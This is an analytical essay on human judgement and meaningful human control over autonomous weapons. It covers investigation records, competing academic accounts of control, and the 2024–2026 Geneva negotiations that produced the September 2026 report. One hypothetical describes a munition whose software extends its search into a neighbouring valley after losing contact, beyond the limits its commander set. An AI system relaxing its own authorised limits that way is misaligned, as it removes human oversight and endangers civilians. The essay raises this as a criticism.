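Investigators also need a record of what the commander's display showed at the time of the attack. A database that staff have since corrected would show what the commander should have seen, and a software update may remove the version that produced the label. An autonomous munition usually destroys its own memory when it strikes. If it had a radio link, it could transmit its sensor data until the last moment. Without one, investigators would have to rely on the settings recorded at launch, the wreckage, and tests of an identical munition in similar conditions.

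An armed force must also be willing to examine the records properly. Hathaway and Khan studied the American military's confidential assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties. They found recurring problems, including inadequate video, incomplete or inaccurate strike logs, and units that investigated themselves. After a 2019 strike at Baghuz, Syria, an analyst wrote in a secure chat that "we just dropped on 50 women and children". The unit that had ordered the strike carried out the casualty assessment. When the incident became public two years later, Central Command said that the strikes had killed sixteen fighters and four civilians, and did not classify another sixty dead as civilians. Later investigators could compare the official account with the chat message, which was written at the time of the strike, although the message does not prove who the dead were.

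Some secrecy is reasonable because logs can reveal what a sensor can detect and how to deceive it, but an independent investigator with security clearance could read them without publishing them. A soldier under fire can't stop to write out reasons, but software can save screens and times automatically. An officer who has a day to plan a search can also take five minutes to record why the area is safe. That note would also protect an honest officer against accusations based on hindsight.

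A good-faith clause is hard to enforce without records of the decision, because an honest officer and a dishonest one can give the same account afterwards. In a criminal trial, the accused gets the benefit of the doubt, so missing evidence usually helps the defence. An armed force that kept no logs could therefore promise good-faith judgement with little risk that anyone would prove a breach. A test of reasonableness also needs records, but investigators can partly apply it using outside evidence, such as satellite images that show a playground.

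At Minab, that outside evidence could show that it was feasible to check the school, but it could not show what any commander knew. Commanders bypassed warnings that appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. If the platform recorded who opened and who dismissed each warning, investigators could tell whether a commander had missed a warning or had seen it and gone ahead.

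## What meaningful human control adds to human judgement

A commander who heeds a late warning can call off a strike only if the weapon has not been launched or can still receive an order to abort. Supporters of meaningful human control therefore want more than an honest, well-documented decision, though they disagree about how much more.

### How the term began

The phrase "meaningful human control" first appeared in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), which responded to British military doctrine. That doctrine reads much like the later good-faith clause. In 2011 the Ministry of Defence had considered an unmanned aircraft that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor. An attack the supervisor authorised would be lawful "provided the human believed that, based on the information available, the attack met" the requirements of IHL. The ministry thought it "only a small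 technical step" to an aircraft that fires based on its own sensor readings, without human authorisation. It considered this "entirely legal" too, as long as the system assessed the legal principles appropriately.

A minister had promised parliament that weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 asked the government to explain what that meant and to commit itself to "meaningful human control over individual attacks". It proposed three requirements for such control. Operators and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

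Nothing on this list requires anyone to be able to stop an attack. An officer could study the valley, launch the munition and accept responsibility for the result with no way to recall it. Power over the weapon became more prominent in the organisation's later papers. *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (Article 36, November 2013) discussed sensor-fused weapons, which search a chosen area for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine and strike the first object that matches. A tractor or a school bus could also match. The commander cannot influence the choice after launch, but can know what else is at risk if the area is small and the search is short. The following May, Article 36 (2014) described existing practice as control over when, where and how people use weapons, "and over their effects".

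Others adopted the phrase but often dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that this left unclear whether the control was over the weapon, its critical functions (such as selecting targets) or each attack. The distinction matters because an armed force can store a munition securely, maintain it well and issue strict orders for its use, yet have little control over what it hits in a particular attack.

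### Four accounts of control

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, start from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. A person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer indicates a target, without understanding the situation, doesn't have control in any substantial sense. From these premises they develop four elements:

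- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. Users can find out what goals the system is pursuing and why it acted, and if it malfunctions, its performance declines gradually instead of failing catastrophically.
- Users have accurate information about the outcome they want, the technology and the place where it will operate.
- A person starts the attack while that information is still relevant, and timely intervention remains possible afterwards.
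- People are accountable to a certain standard, including those in the organisations that produce the system.

Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from another system or process instead of a person, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. A munition that reliably switched itself off when civilians approached might therefore qualify. Roff and Moyes also extend control from design and training before a war to accountability after it.

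Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, began with what armed forces already do. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range may have only seconds to decide and relies entirely on sensors and computers. Horowitz and Scharre consider the pilot to be in control because the pilot knows enough about the missile, the target and the situation to judge whether firing is lawful. Their account has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons; they have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful; and design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use.

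Horowitz and Scharre think a trained person can control a "fire and forget" weapon by knowing how it will behave and what its limits are. They reject a general requirement to be able to abort an attack after launch because they consider it unfeasible and without precedent.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its account of control on the philosophy of moral responsibility. In the theory it adapts, people control an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting under a powerful phobia may cause an action without controlling it in this sense, because even a strong reason to act differently would not have changed what they did.

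They extend this idea to people and machines working together through two conditions, called tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If children arrive at a target and the people responsible would treat this as a reason not to fire, the system has to behave differently. A system can produce good results while responding to the wrong facts. In one experiment, a program appeared to distinguish wolves from huskies but was actually detecting snow in the background. It would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf, however good its earlier results were.

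Tracing requires a link from the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who properly understands the system. The usual example is a drunk driver, who may be unable to drive safely at the moment of a crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, an officer who can't stop a munition in its second hour may be responsible for having launched it.

The ICRC focuses on the effects of an attack, which users need to be able to anticipate, direct and limit. Its 2019 paper on the technical side of control distinguishes reliability, which is how often a system fails, from predictability, which is knowing how it will perform in particular circumstances. It also distinguishes knowing how a system works from knowing what will result. The officer may understand exactly how the munition matches radar signals and still not know which radar it will find. Limits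 on the task, place, area and time make the outcome more predictable. The paper calls human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon, an "absolute minimum", but adds that even this is not a complete solution. In a joint project with the ICRC, SIPRI (2020) asked what type and degree of control people need in practice, however sophisticated the technology becomes.

All these accounts require someone to understand the weapon. Article 36's *Key comments on the current CCW GGE 'rolling text' on autonomous weapons* (2025) identified two major elements missing from the draft states were then considering, one of which was a clear duty on users to understand a system and its likely effects. The accounts differ more over what a person must be able to do once the attack has begun.

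### Judgement and control in four cases

Suppose first that the officer in the valley has both judgement and control. The officer studies the intelligence, limits the search to a small area and a short time, watches through a drone and can recall the munition. When the families stop beside the radar, the officer sees them, decides that the strike must not go ahead and recalls the munition. All four accounts treat this as control, provided the munition is well tested and someone is accountable for the result. Control reduces the risk of a wrongful strike but does not remove it, since the families could still die if they arrived two seconds before impact.

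An equally careful officer exercises judgement without control by launching a munition that has no radio link and no way to limit the area or duration of its search. The officer honestly believes that every matching radar within range is military and far from civilians. The munition will search for six hours, until its fuel runs out. If the officer learns during that time that the families have arrived, the officer can do nothing to protect them.

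The lack of control also weakens the original judgement, because even an honest forecast of what the munition will meet over such a large area in six hours will often be unreasonable. If the same munition searched one corner of the valley for three minutes, Horowitz and Scharre could reasonably say that the officer controlled it even without a radio link.

Control without judgement looks safer than it is. Suppose an operator has a live picture and a working stop button, and software proposes one radar after another as a target. The operator approves every proposal without looking, perhaps out of automation bias. When the families appear on the screen, the operator could stop the attack but doesn't notice them. Article 36's *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) welcomes shutdown mechanisms as one way of limiting an attack, but cautions against seeing them as a solution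 in themselves.

An operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on, launching munitions that nobody can limit or recall, exercises neither judgement nor control. This is unacceptable under every account. An army could still name the operator as accountable, so accountability cannot replace the other elements.

Human judgement and meaningful human control depend on each other. Suppose, for example, that an armed force plans 100 launches. In ten of them civilians are already near the target, and in another 20 they arrive after launch. The force catches eight of the first ten cases through careful judgement beforehand, and 16 of the other 20 through careful supervision with a working recall.

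| Case | Dangerous from the start and not prevented | Dangerous later and not stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgement with control | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Judgement without control | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| Control without judgement | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Neither | 10 | 20 | 30 |

An operator who never considers using the stop button does no better than one without it. For the careful officer, the benefit of control depends on how much changes after launch. If the target were a warship in empty sea, and civilians arrived after only one launch in 100, judgement alone would leave three dangerous launches instead of 22.

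The accounts differ in how well they identify the two mixed cases.

| Account | Judgement without control | Control without judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Good-faith clause, 2019 | Misses it, because the officer judged honestly | Catches it, unless blind trust in software counts as a judgement |
| Article 36, April 2013 | Catches it only if information about so large an area is inadequate | Could miss an operator who has the information but ignores it |
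| Roff and Moyes | Catches it, because timely intervention is impossible | Catches it, because the operator acts without awareness |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Catches it if the officer cannot know enough, or the design prevents effective control | Catches it, because the operator makes no conscious decision |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Catches it, unless the munition itself responds to civilians | Catches it, unless the software responds to the right reasons without the operator |
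| ICRC's control over effects | Catches it, because nobody can limit the effects | Needs a duty to judge as well, because the operator has the power but does not use it |

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account is unusual because it does not always require the operator's own reasons to guide the weapon. The reasons of designers, commanders or lawmakers may be enough. If software prevented strikes near civilians as reliably as a careful person would, the system could meet the tracking condition even with an idle operator. This is attractive as a way to protect the families, but it fits poorly with the 2019 agreement that human beings must make certain judgements themselves.

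### Objections to the term

The most common complaint about the term "meaningful human control" is that "meaningful" is unclear. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the United States has criticised the term as subjective and ambiguous, and that it still has no universally accepted definition. Ten years earlier, Horowitz and Scharre warned that it could become a pleasant-sounding catchphrase that seems to settle a problem without doing so.

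Article 36 replied that the word "meaningful" was supposed to mark a place for negotiation. If it were replaced with "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary", states would still have to decide what kind of control they need. This is a good answer to the United States in particular, because Directive 3000.09 relies on the equally open phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It is a weaker defence of using the term alone in a treaty, because an officer needs to know before launch whether a two-hour search is allowed, and a court cannot fairly punish someone for breaking a rule whose content states have yet to negotiate.

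Heather Roff, who helped develop the concept, is also disappointed with how the debate has gone. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, written shortly after a 2024 conference in Vienna, she recalls that Moyes privately called meaningful human control a "political concept" for bringing states to the negotiating table. She complains that people keep changing the standard. In her view, meaningful human control has always meant processes and rules for managing force, and is much the same as the American "appropriate human judgment".

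*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Ekelhof and Eklund that found four elements recurring across definitions of meaningful human control: trained and informed operators, a means of effective intervention, thorough testing, and accountability across the system's life. The main dispute is over intervention, which Horowitz and Scharre do not require in every attack.

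Another objection is that the term treats a means as an end. The United States argued in 2018 that people value control because it helps them use weapons lawfully. Horowitz and Scharre ask what problem would remain if an autonomous weapon could satisfy distinction, proportionality and every other rule. *Autonomous control is human control*, on the ICRC's blog, similarly argues that attackers may sometimes meet their legal duties by relying on an autonomous weapon, while other attacks may need much more direct human involvement. If a munition could detect the families and turn away faster than the officer could react, a rule requiring direct human control might lead to their deaths.

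Supporters can answer that nobody knows in advance that a weapon will always comply with the law. Horowitz and Scharre themselves list controllability as a separate concern, because a weapon that is lawful when it works properly could strike many wrong targets if it malfunctions or meets something its designers did not expect. On this argument, control is still a means to an end, but it is hard to replace while testing is incomplete. The objection barely weakens the ICRC's account, which already judges control by its effects. It is much stronger against the view that people must keep control even if doing so makes no attack more lawful or less harmful.

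Some definitions of meaningful human control would rule out weapons that armed forces have used for centuries. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of experts that campaigns on autonomous weapons, said that a commander must have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly stopping the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody has had full awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a person who throws a rock can't call it back. At least 30 countries have supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft without a person approving each shot.

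They are right about "full" awareness, and they prefer Article 36's requirement of "adequate" information. But a catapult's rock, like an artillery shell, lands before much can change. Article 36 suggests that intervention may become necessary for weapons that operate for longer. That rule would exempt catapults and most artillery but still cover the six-hour search.

The last objection comes from how armed forces divide their work. When soldiers storm a building, a senior commander has set the rules of engagement, a local commander has authorised the mission and each soldier decides whether to shoot. Horowitz and Scharre consider all these decisions meaningful, so they see no single point where control must lie. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019) similarly argues that in planned air strikes the most meaningful control probably lies with whoever gives final approval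 to the target, because the pilot has to position the aircraft and watch for enemy missiles under heavy stress.

Roff and Moyes can accommodate much of this, since their account already covers designers, commanders and investigators. Still, spreading control across an organisation can hide the fact that nobody has it at a given moment. The engineer can change the software only before launch, the commander can refuse only at approval, and the pilot may have left by the time the families arrive. Each had some control, but none can now stop the munition. An armed force that relies on shared control should be able to name who could intervene at each stage, or explain why the limits set earlier make intervention unnecessary.

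### The proposal for "meaningful human command"

Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with command. They argue that control assumes close supervision, which gives up the speed of autonomous systems and depends on radio links that an enemy can jam. Their model is mission command, in which a leader states the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry out the task. They credit the term to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who used it differently. Devitt proposed "advance control directives", instructions that limit what a system may do in a range of situations, by analogy with the directives patients write in case they later cannot make medical decisions.

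In a fictional example, an unmanned ground vehicle takes a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to prioritise concealment over speed. If a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails, so it takes the detour. The commander learns of the change partway through and approves it.

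This seems sensible for a medical evacuation, since waiting by the tree could kill the soldier, but an attack is different. Suppose the munition finds no radars in the valley and loses its radio link, and its software calculates that the officer's wider purpose of destroying the enemy's air defences justifies searching the next valley. The officer has made no judgement about the people who live there. The munition would be following the commander's intent as its software represents it, but outside the limits that made it possible to judge the original attack.

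The comparison with human subordinates is also weaker than it looks. A lieutenant who changes the plan has to apply the law to the new situation and can refuse to attack. Article 36 points out that a machine in the same position only carries out a process, because the law addresses people. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not carry over to machines, but they think a commander can become confident enough in a system to delegate to it within set limits.

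If those bounds are fixed, so that the munition must stop at the edge of the valley whatever its orders seem to imply, command comes close to control through limits on area and time. Roff would say that meaningful human control never required constant physical control. The term "command" is useful for describing who gives an order and why, but command gives less protection than control if the machine may relax its own limits when it loses contact.

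### Human dignity

Some supporters of meaningful human control would require it even over a weapon that obeyed every rule, for example a munition that hunted soldiers and never mistook a civilian, or a soldier who was surrendering, for a lawful target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven record that the Holy See and others consider it wrong in principle to let a machine, however advanced, control whether a person lives or dies. The philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Horowitz and Scharre cite, derives a requirement of human control from the rights to dignity in the Geneva Conventions and other documents. Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) objects that such weapons would take over life-and-death decisions that only humans have made until now.

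Article 36 argues more specifically that a weapon that targets people reduces them to objects for sensors to detect, which affronts their dignity, and it wants a complete ban on such weapons. It also argues in its 2013 paper that weighing civilian lives against military advantage takes moral agency, and that compliance with the law has value partly because people choose to comply when they could do otherwise. A machine that calculates an acceptable number of deaths has made no such choice, even if a conscientious commander would have arrived at the same number.

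Critics can point out that war already kills people whom nobody has considered as individuals. A gunner who shells a trench knows little about the soldiers inside it. Roff thinks appeals to dignity often disguise the real issue, which is what tasks a commander may delegate. She also thinks just war theory, the philosophical study of when and how war can be right, does not require a killer to be physically near the victim. If an unguided mortar would kill more people than a more accurate weapon, she considers it wrong to prefer the mortar just because a person fired it.

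Her example is persuasive where the choice is between more deaths and fewer. A supporter of the dignity argument has to say how many additional deaths would be worth accepting to have a person make the decision, and any number above zero is hard to defend to the families of those who die. But the argument still has some merit when both weapons would cause the same harm. Many people would still see a difference between a soldier killed because someone decided it was necessary and one killed because a sensor reading crossed a threshold.

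Even then, the dignity argument gives limited support to control itself. It has little bearing on a munition that targets unoccupied radars, because the weapon is not selecting a person to kill. For a munition that targets soldiers, a recall button would not answer the objection if the officer never considered the people the munition was about to strike. The argument supports a requirement for human judgement about those people, and control matters mainly because a decision to spare them has to reach the weapon in time.

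## How states joined control and judgement in the Geneva text of 2024 to 2026

The 2019 good-faith clause requires people to judge, but doesn't require them to have any power over the weapon afterwards. Between 2024 and 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) negotiated a text that covers both judgement and control. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, according to its Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Its mandate was to produce "a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature, so states could negotiate the content before deciding whether it would become a treaty.

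### The drafts up to July 2026

The GGE worked from a rolling text that the Chair introduced at its second session of 2024. The version of 8 November 2024 already treated human control and judgement as essential to the use and effects of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) lists further versions dated 26 November 2024 and 12 May 2025. The 2025 drafts called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the human role vary with the weapon and the situation.

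That phrase postponed the main argument. In questions published by Reaching Critical Will, the Chair asked delegations in June 2025 whether people always had to exercise judgement and control while a weapon was selecting and engaging targets, or could sometimes do so indirectly, before the weapon made its own selection. Delegations were still debating the phrase that September, but 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reports.

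The December 2025 draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS made context-appropriate human judgement and control "needed to ensure" that the weapons' use and effects comply with international law. It listed five measures that states should take:

- Operate the weapons under a responsible chain of command and control, with a human assessment of legal obligations and due regard for ethics.
- Make sure users can anticipate and control the effects, including by limiting the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements.
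- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention.
- Make sure the weapon can be deactivated in time "and/or" can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
- Keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and use it only against "military objects".

Under these measures, the officer in the valley would have had to limit the munition's targets, area, time and number of strikes. Because of the words "and/or", the officer would not necessarily have needed a radio link. A munition that destroyed itself after two hours could have met the fourth measure, but this would not have helped families who arrived after one hour.

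By July 2026 the Chair had replaced "context-appropriate" with an explanation that human judgement and control did not imply constant direct human control. The new draft also no longer restricted the weapons' targets to military objects. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to restore this restriction and tighten it to allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC also regretted that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people, but considered the draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations.

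| Text | How it describes the human role |
|---|---|
| November 2024 draft | Human control and judgement are essential to the weapons' use and effects |
| 2025 drafts | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" |
| July 2026 draft | Human judgement and control, which need not be constant and direct |
| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | "Control and human judgment", with people exercising control "directly or indirectly" |
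| Report adopted in September 2026 | Control and human judgement, to ensure compliance with international law applicable in armed conflict |

### Why "human" moved from control to judgement

The GGE opened its last session in Geneva on 31 August 2026. The UN publishes unofficial transcripts of the debate, produced by speech-recognition software. They sometimes contain errors, such as "controlling human judgment" for "control and human judgment". The delegations' positions are clear, but the wording of some proposals in them may be slightly wrong.

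Before the session, the Chair had suggested two changes to the core paragraph. He changed "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment" because several delegations had found it ambiguous to put "human" before "control". He also added that human beings exercise such control "directly or indirectly", provided they "determine on the basis of the anticipated effects of the attack" that the use will comply with IHL. He explains the changes in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the transcript for the morning of 1 September. He asked states to treat the two changes as a package.

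The new phrase applies "human" only to judgement, and no longer to control as well, so a machine might supply some of the control. The United States welcomed the change because the GGE had never agreed on the term "human control", and because automated controls in weapons had carried out human judgements for decades. Israel thought the old phrase encouraged people to read it as a duty of continuous human control.

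The United Kingdom gave the fullest defence of the new order, in the United Nations transcript of the afternoon session. It argued that direct human action is only one of the controls that may be needed, but that judgement must remain human. On the British reading, people decide what the law requires and carry out that decision through "measures of control" on the weapon and on how and where they use it. The officer's two-hour limit would be such a measure, even though the munition's software enforces it. Finland added that onboard software may be able to abort an attack when a person no longer can.

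Portugal feared that someone could read the new phrase as permitting control without a person in the loop. Pakistan pointed out that control is as human as judgement, because people set the area, the duration and the target profile. Egypt argued that judgement should come first because control exists to carry it out. If control came first, a state might claim to comply because its weapon had good technical controls, and treat human judgement as an afterthought. Sweden and Belgium had originally wanted meaningful human control, so even the old phrase was a concession for them.

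Software might turn the munition away from the families faster than the officer could, but a person still has to decide when it should do so. The Chair's second sentence partly addresses the critics' objection by assigning control to human beings, which is why Greece accepted the new order. How much people must do then depends on what "indirectly" means.

Czechia takes indirect control to include setting a target profile, limits on area and time, and conditions for switching the weapon on and off, all before deployment. It does not include handing the legal assessment to another autonomous system. Sri Lanka called the word "indirect" a legal loophole that could reduce human control to programming before the mission. The ICRC accepted that IHL does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. It reads existing rules as requiring people to control the weapon's effects in the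 circumstances of each attack. On that reading, a very short search in an empty valley could be acceptable without a radio link, but indirect control would not be enough for a search whose effects nobody could limit.

### Good faith in the American proposal

The United States also objected to the condition that people "determine" compliance. It agreed that IHL requires certain judgements in good faith, but denied that existing law requires people to find specifically that the use will be lawful, or that they can always do so. Israel thought the condition might require a human decision for each use, which would contradict the idea of indirect control. Russia asked who would decide whether someone had forecast the effects correctly. Courts can already use the Yugoslavia tribunal's test of the reasonably well-informed person to answer that question.

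The American alternative added the 2019 clause to the paragraph on context. Under this version, when people decide which control measures are feasible and will limit an attack's effects as the law requires, they should consider certain factors "in good faith" and on "the information available at the time". These factors include the operational context, human capabilities and limitations, and the characteristics of the weapon. The United States said it took the wording from paragraph 17(f) of the 2019 report. India also wanted the new text to reflect that paragraph.

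Israel said it could consider the proposal positively, but described the information as "reasonably available". It added that the wording would keep the assessment based on the circumstances "actually known" to the people making it. These standards differ, because a report that the officer could get with one phone call but hasn't read is reasonably available but not actually known. The American wording included neither phrase, so it would have repeated the ambiguity of the 2019 clause.

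In 2019 the standard of good faith applied to the judgements that the rules on attacks require. The proposal would also apply it to how much control a person needs over the weapon. Good faith alone would excuse an officer who honestly concluded that a radio link was not feasible, even if a competent colleague would have found a munition with one in the next hangar. But the American text tied the choice to what the rules on attacks require, so the officer's mistake could still breach the separate duty to take feasible precautions.

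### Whether an honest forecast is enough

Pakistan criticised the Chair's condition for demanding too little. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate warned that a state could satisfy the paragraph by forecasting in good faith that a weapon would comply with IHL, without any capacity to constrain what the weapon then did. An officer who honestly expects compliance but has no radio link to the munition is in this position.

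Pakistan thought its position was closer to that of the United States than it seemed, because both wanted people to "give effect" to their judgements. They differed over what this requires. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If giving effect to a judgement requires only care, a diligent commander has done enough even when nobody can restrain the weapon.

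Ireland had already proposed wording to close this gap. It accepted the new word order and direct or indirect control, and its text stated that constant direct human control was unnecessary. But the text required people to make the necessary judgement and, "throughout the operation of the system", to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment". Ireland wanted to prevent a single decision before activation from substituting for human judgement indefinitely, arguing that such a decision means less the longer the weapon operates.

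Several Latin American states, including Brazil and Mexico, supported the Irish approach, and France found parts of it promising. Singapore objected to the requirement that the capacity last throughout the operation. Missiles may reach an air-defence system within seconds, leaving a person too little time to understand the situation and intervene meaningfully. Singapore also thought the Irish text implied constant human control and so contradicted the idea of autonomy. Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which nobody can call off the attack. Finland and Germany preferred to delete "throughout the operation of the system".

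Norway proposed a longer version that required people to be able to give effect to their judgements "including where reassessment is required by changing circumstances". It linked this requirement to the duty of constant care in *Additional Protocol I*. Norway replied to Singapore that its wording did not imply constant control. If the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply that judgement to the weapon at that point.

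Norway's reply is a good one for air defence. The crew judges the situation when it switches the system on, and again if it learns, for example, that a friendly aircraft will cross its sector. It needs to be able to hold fire then, but does not need to assess each missile in the last few seconds. Singapore's example also does little to justify a two-hour search, which may leave plenty of time to act. Norway's reply still leaves states to argue about when the law requires a new judgement. The shorter text that Germany and Finland preferred would leave more room for argument, because it would not specify whether a capacity that ends at launch is enough.

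| Proposal | What people must do | What power they must have over the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, August | Determine from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with IHL | Direct or indirect control, with examples in a later paragraph |
| Russia | Exercise control in accordance with IHL | Direct or indirect control, by methods each state chooses |
| Israel | Exercise control, provided that the use complies with IHL | Direct or indirect control, including through measures before use |
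| United States | Make certain judgements in good faith and give effect to them | Direct or indirect control, including through measures before use |
| Ireland | Judge that the effects will comply with IHL in the circumstances | Capacity to give effect to the judgement throughout the operation |
| Norway | Make the necessary judgements, again if circumstances require | Capacity to give effect to each of those judgements |

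### The measures attached to control

The core paragraph's practical effect depended on the list of measures. The Chair's August version kept four of the five measures in the December draft. It did not use words such as "must" or "should", and stated only that the measures "include inter alia" those on the list.

States then disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. The ICRC considered all four measures a minimum for every autonomous weapon, although the details would vary. It pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or duration. Australia, Canada and South Korea regarded the measures as examples that states could choose from according to the circumstances. Norway liked the Chair's wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

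The United States took a position between these. It considered three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command through which people apply the rules on attacks, an assessment of the expected harm to civilians, and steps to limit that harm. Other measures, such as deactivation, would apply only where feasible. The officer in the valley would therefore have to do more than judge honestly, but might have no way to recall the munition.

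Most delegations accepted a responsible chain of command. They disagreed over whether the measure should also require a human to assess the legal obligations. Russia and Israel wanted the text of the measure to end before that requirement. China accepted the word "responsible" to be flexible, although it considered the word subjective. An army could satisfy the shortened measure by putting an officer in charge, and the measure would not require that officer to assess the attack.

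The Chair's August version kept limits on targets, time and area but removed the limit on the number of engagements. The Chair argued that "scale of the operation" already covered it and that states had not agreed on a separate limit. Czechia supported the deletion because a defence facing many incoming threats might have to fire many times in a few seconds. Egypt called the limit one of the few measurable safeguards in the text. Norway wanted to keep it so that people would have to reauthorise a weapon after a certain number of engagements.

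Czechia's example is a reason not to set the same numerical limit for all weapons, but the earlier draft had not done so, and a ship's crew could have chosen a high limit. In the valley, a low limit would be useful. If each strike had an independent 1% chance of error, a limit of three strikes would keep the chance of any mistake at about 3%, instead of 39% for fifty strikes. The Chair did not mention restoring the limit when he presented the next draft on 3 September.

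Under the measure on mission parameters, only a human could make or authorise a substantial change to the weapon's targets or mission. The Chair extended this beyond active operations. Türkiye objected that a weapon facing jamming or a cyberattack may have to adapt to defend itself or finish its mission. Belgium noted that the draft did not specify which human had to approve a change. It worried that an employee of the manufacturer might do so, and wanted someone operating the system to decide. Israel would have prohibited only changes that violated IHL, because people can set legal and technical limits on updates in advance. If nobody had set such limits, Israel's version could leave the software to determine whether a change to the mission, such as extending the search to the next valley, was lawful.

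The deactivation measure required that people be able to deactivate or neutralise the weapon in a timely manner. India replied that this is not always possible and that redirecting a weapon may work just as well. China wanted developers to build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". The United States objected to "timely" because IHL sets no general time limit on a weapon's operation. Drawing on the CCW's protocol on mines, it proposed neutralising a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose. This proposal would not help the families beside the radar, because the munition would still be serving its military purpose.

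The United States also responded to Ireland's concern about long operations by proposing feasible measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or otherwise to monitor the weapon and intervene. The United States was the main opponent of the term "human control", and this proposal brought it substantially closer to what supporters of control had wanted. The proposal's value would depend on who decided what was feasible, and on whether an armed force could make intervention unfeasible by buying weapons without a radio link.

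### The report of September 2026

On 3 September the Chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he told delegations they had a day and a half to finish. He had deleted a paragraph against manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, though Brazil expected later work to resolve the issue. Switzerland described the draft as the minimum basis for moving forward.

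The next evening the Chair stopped the clock, a diplomatic practice that lets a meeting continue past its deadline. This is why he dates the adoption to 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the talks ended in the early hours of 5 September. According to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the Netherlands announced an agreement among 128 countries before the text was public. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

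The United Nations transcript of the preparatory meeting records the Chair's description of the report the following week. By that account, the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict", so it keeps the new word order, with control before human judgement. It specifies how people exercise both and lists relevant measures. It also requires that people can understand the weapons' use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

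It is less clear what happened to the American wording on good faith. Neither the Chair's account of the adopted report nor Human Rights Watch's mentions it. On 3 September the Chair said he had rewritten the paragraph on context to balance the different arguments, but he did not say whether good faith was among them. By the next evening the measures had moved from paragraph 37 to paragraph 36, so states must have merged or removed an earlier paragraph, possibly the one on context.

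The Chair also recorded how states understood the definition of an autonomous weapon, which determines where the human-role requirements apply. He says in the United Nations transcript from 4 September that a weapon falls outside the definition if the people responsible for the attack have chosen the specific target or group of targets, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a class of targets and the weapon selects which members to strike, it falls within the definition. The definition therefore covers the radar-hunting munition.

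Türkiye recorded a narrow reading of the text at the same meeting. It argued that "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond existing IHL and does not require constant direct human control in every phase. On this reading, weapons could still carry out autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters a person had already authorised. Words such as "must" would apply to each state only as far as its existing obligations went. This matters to Türkiye because it has not joined *Additional Protocol I*. One state's statement does not change a text that all the states adopted, but Türkiye can point to it if others later cite the text as proof of a new duty of control.

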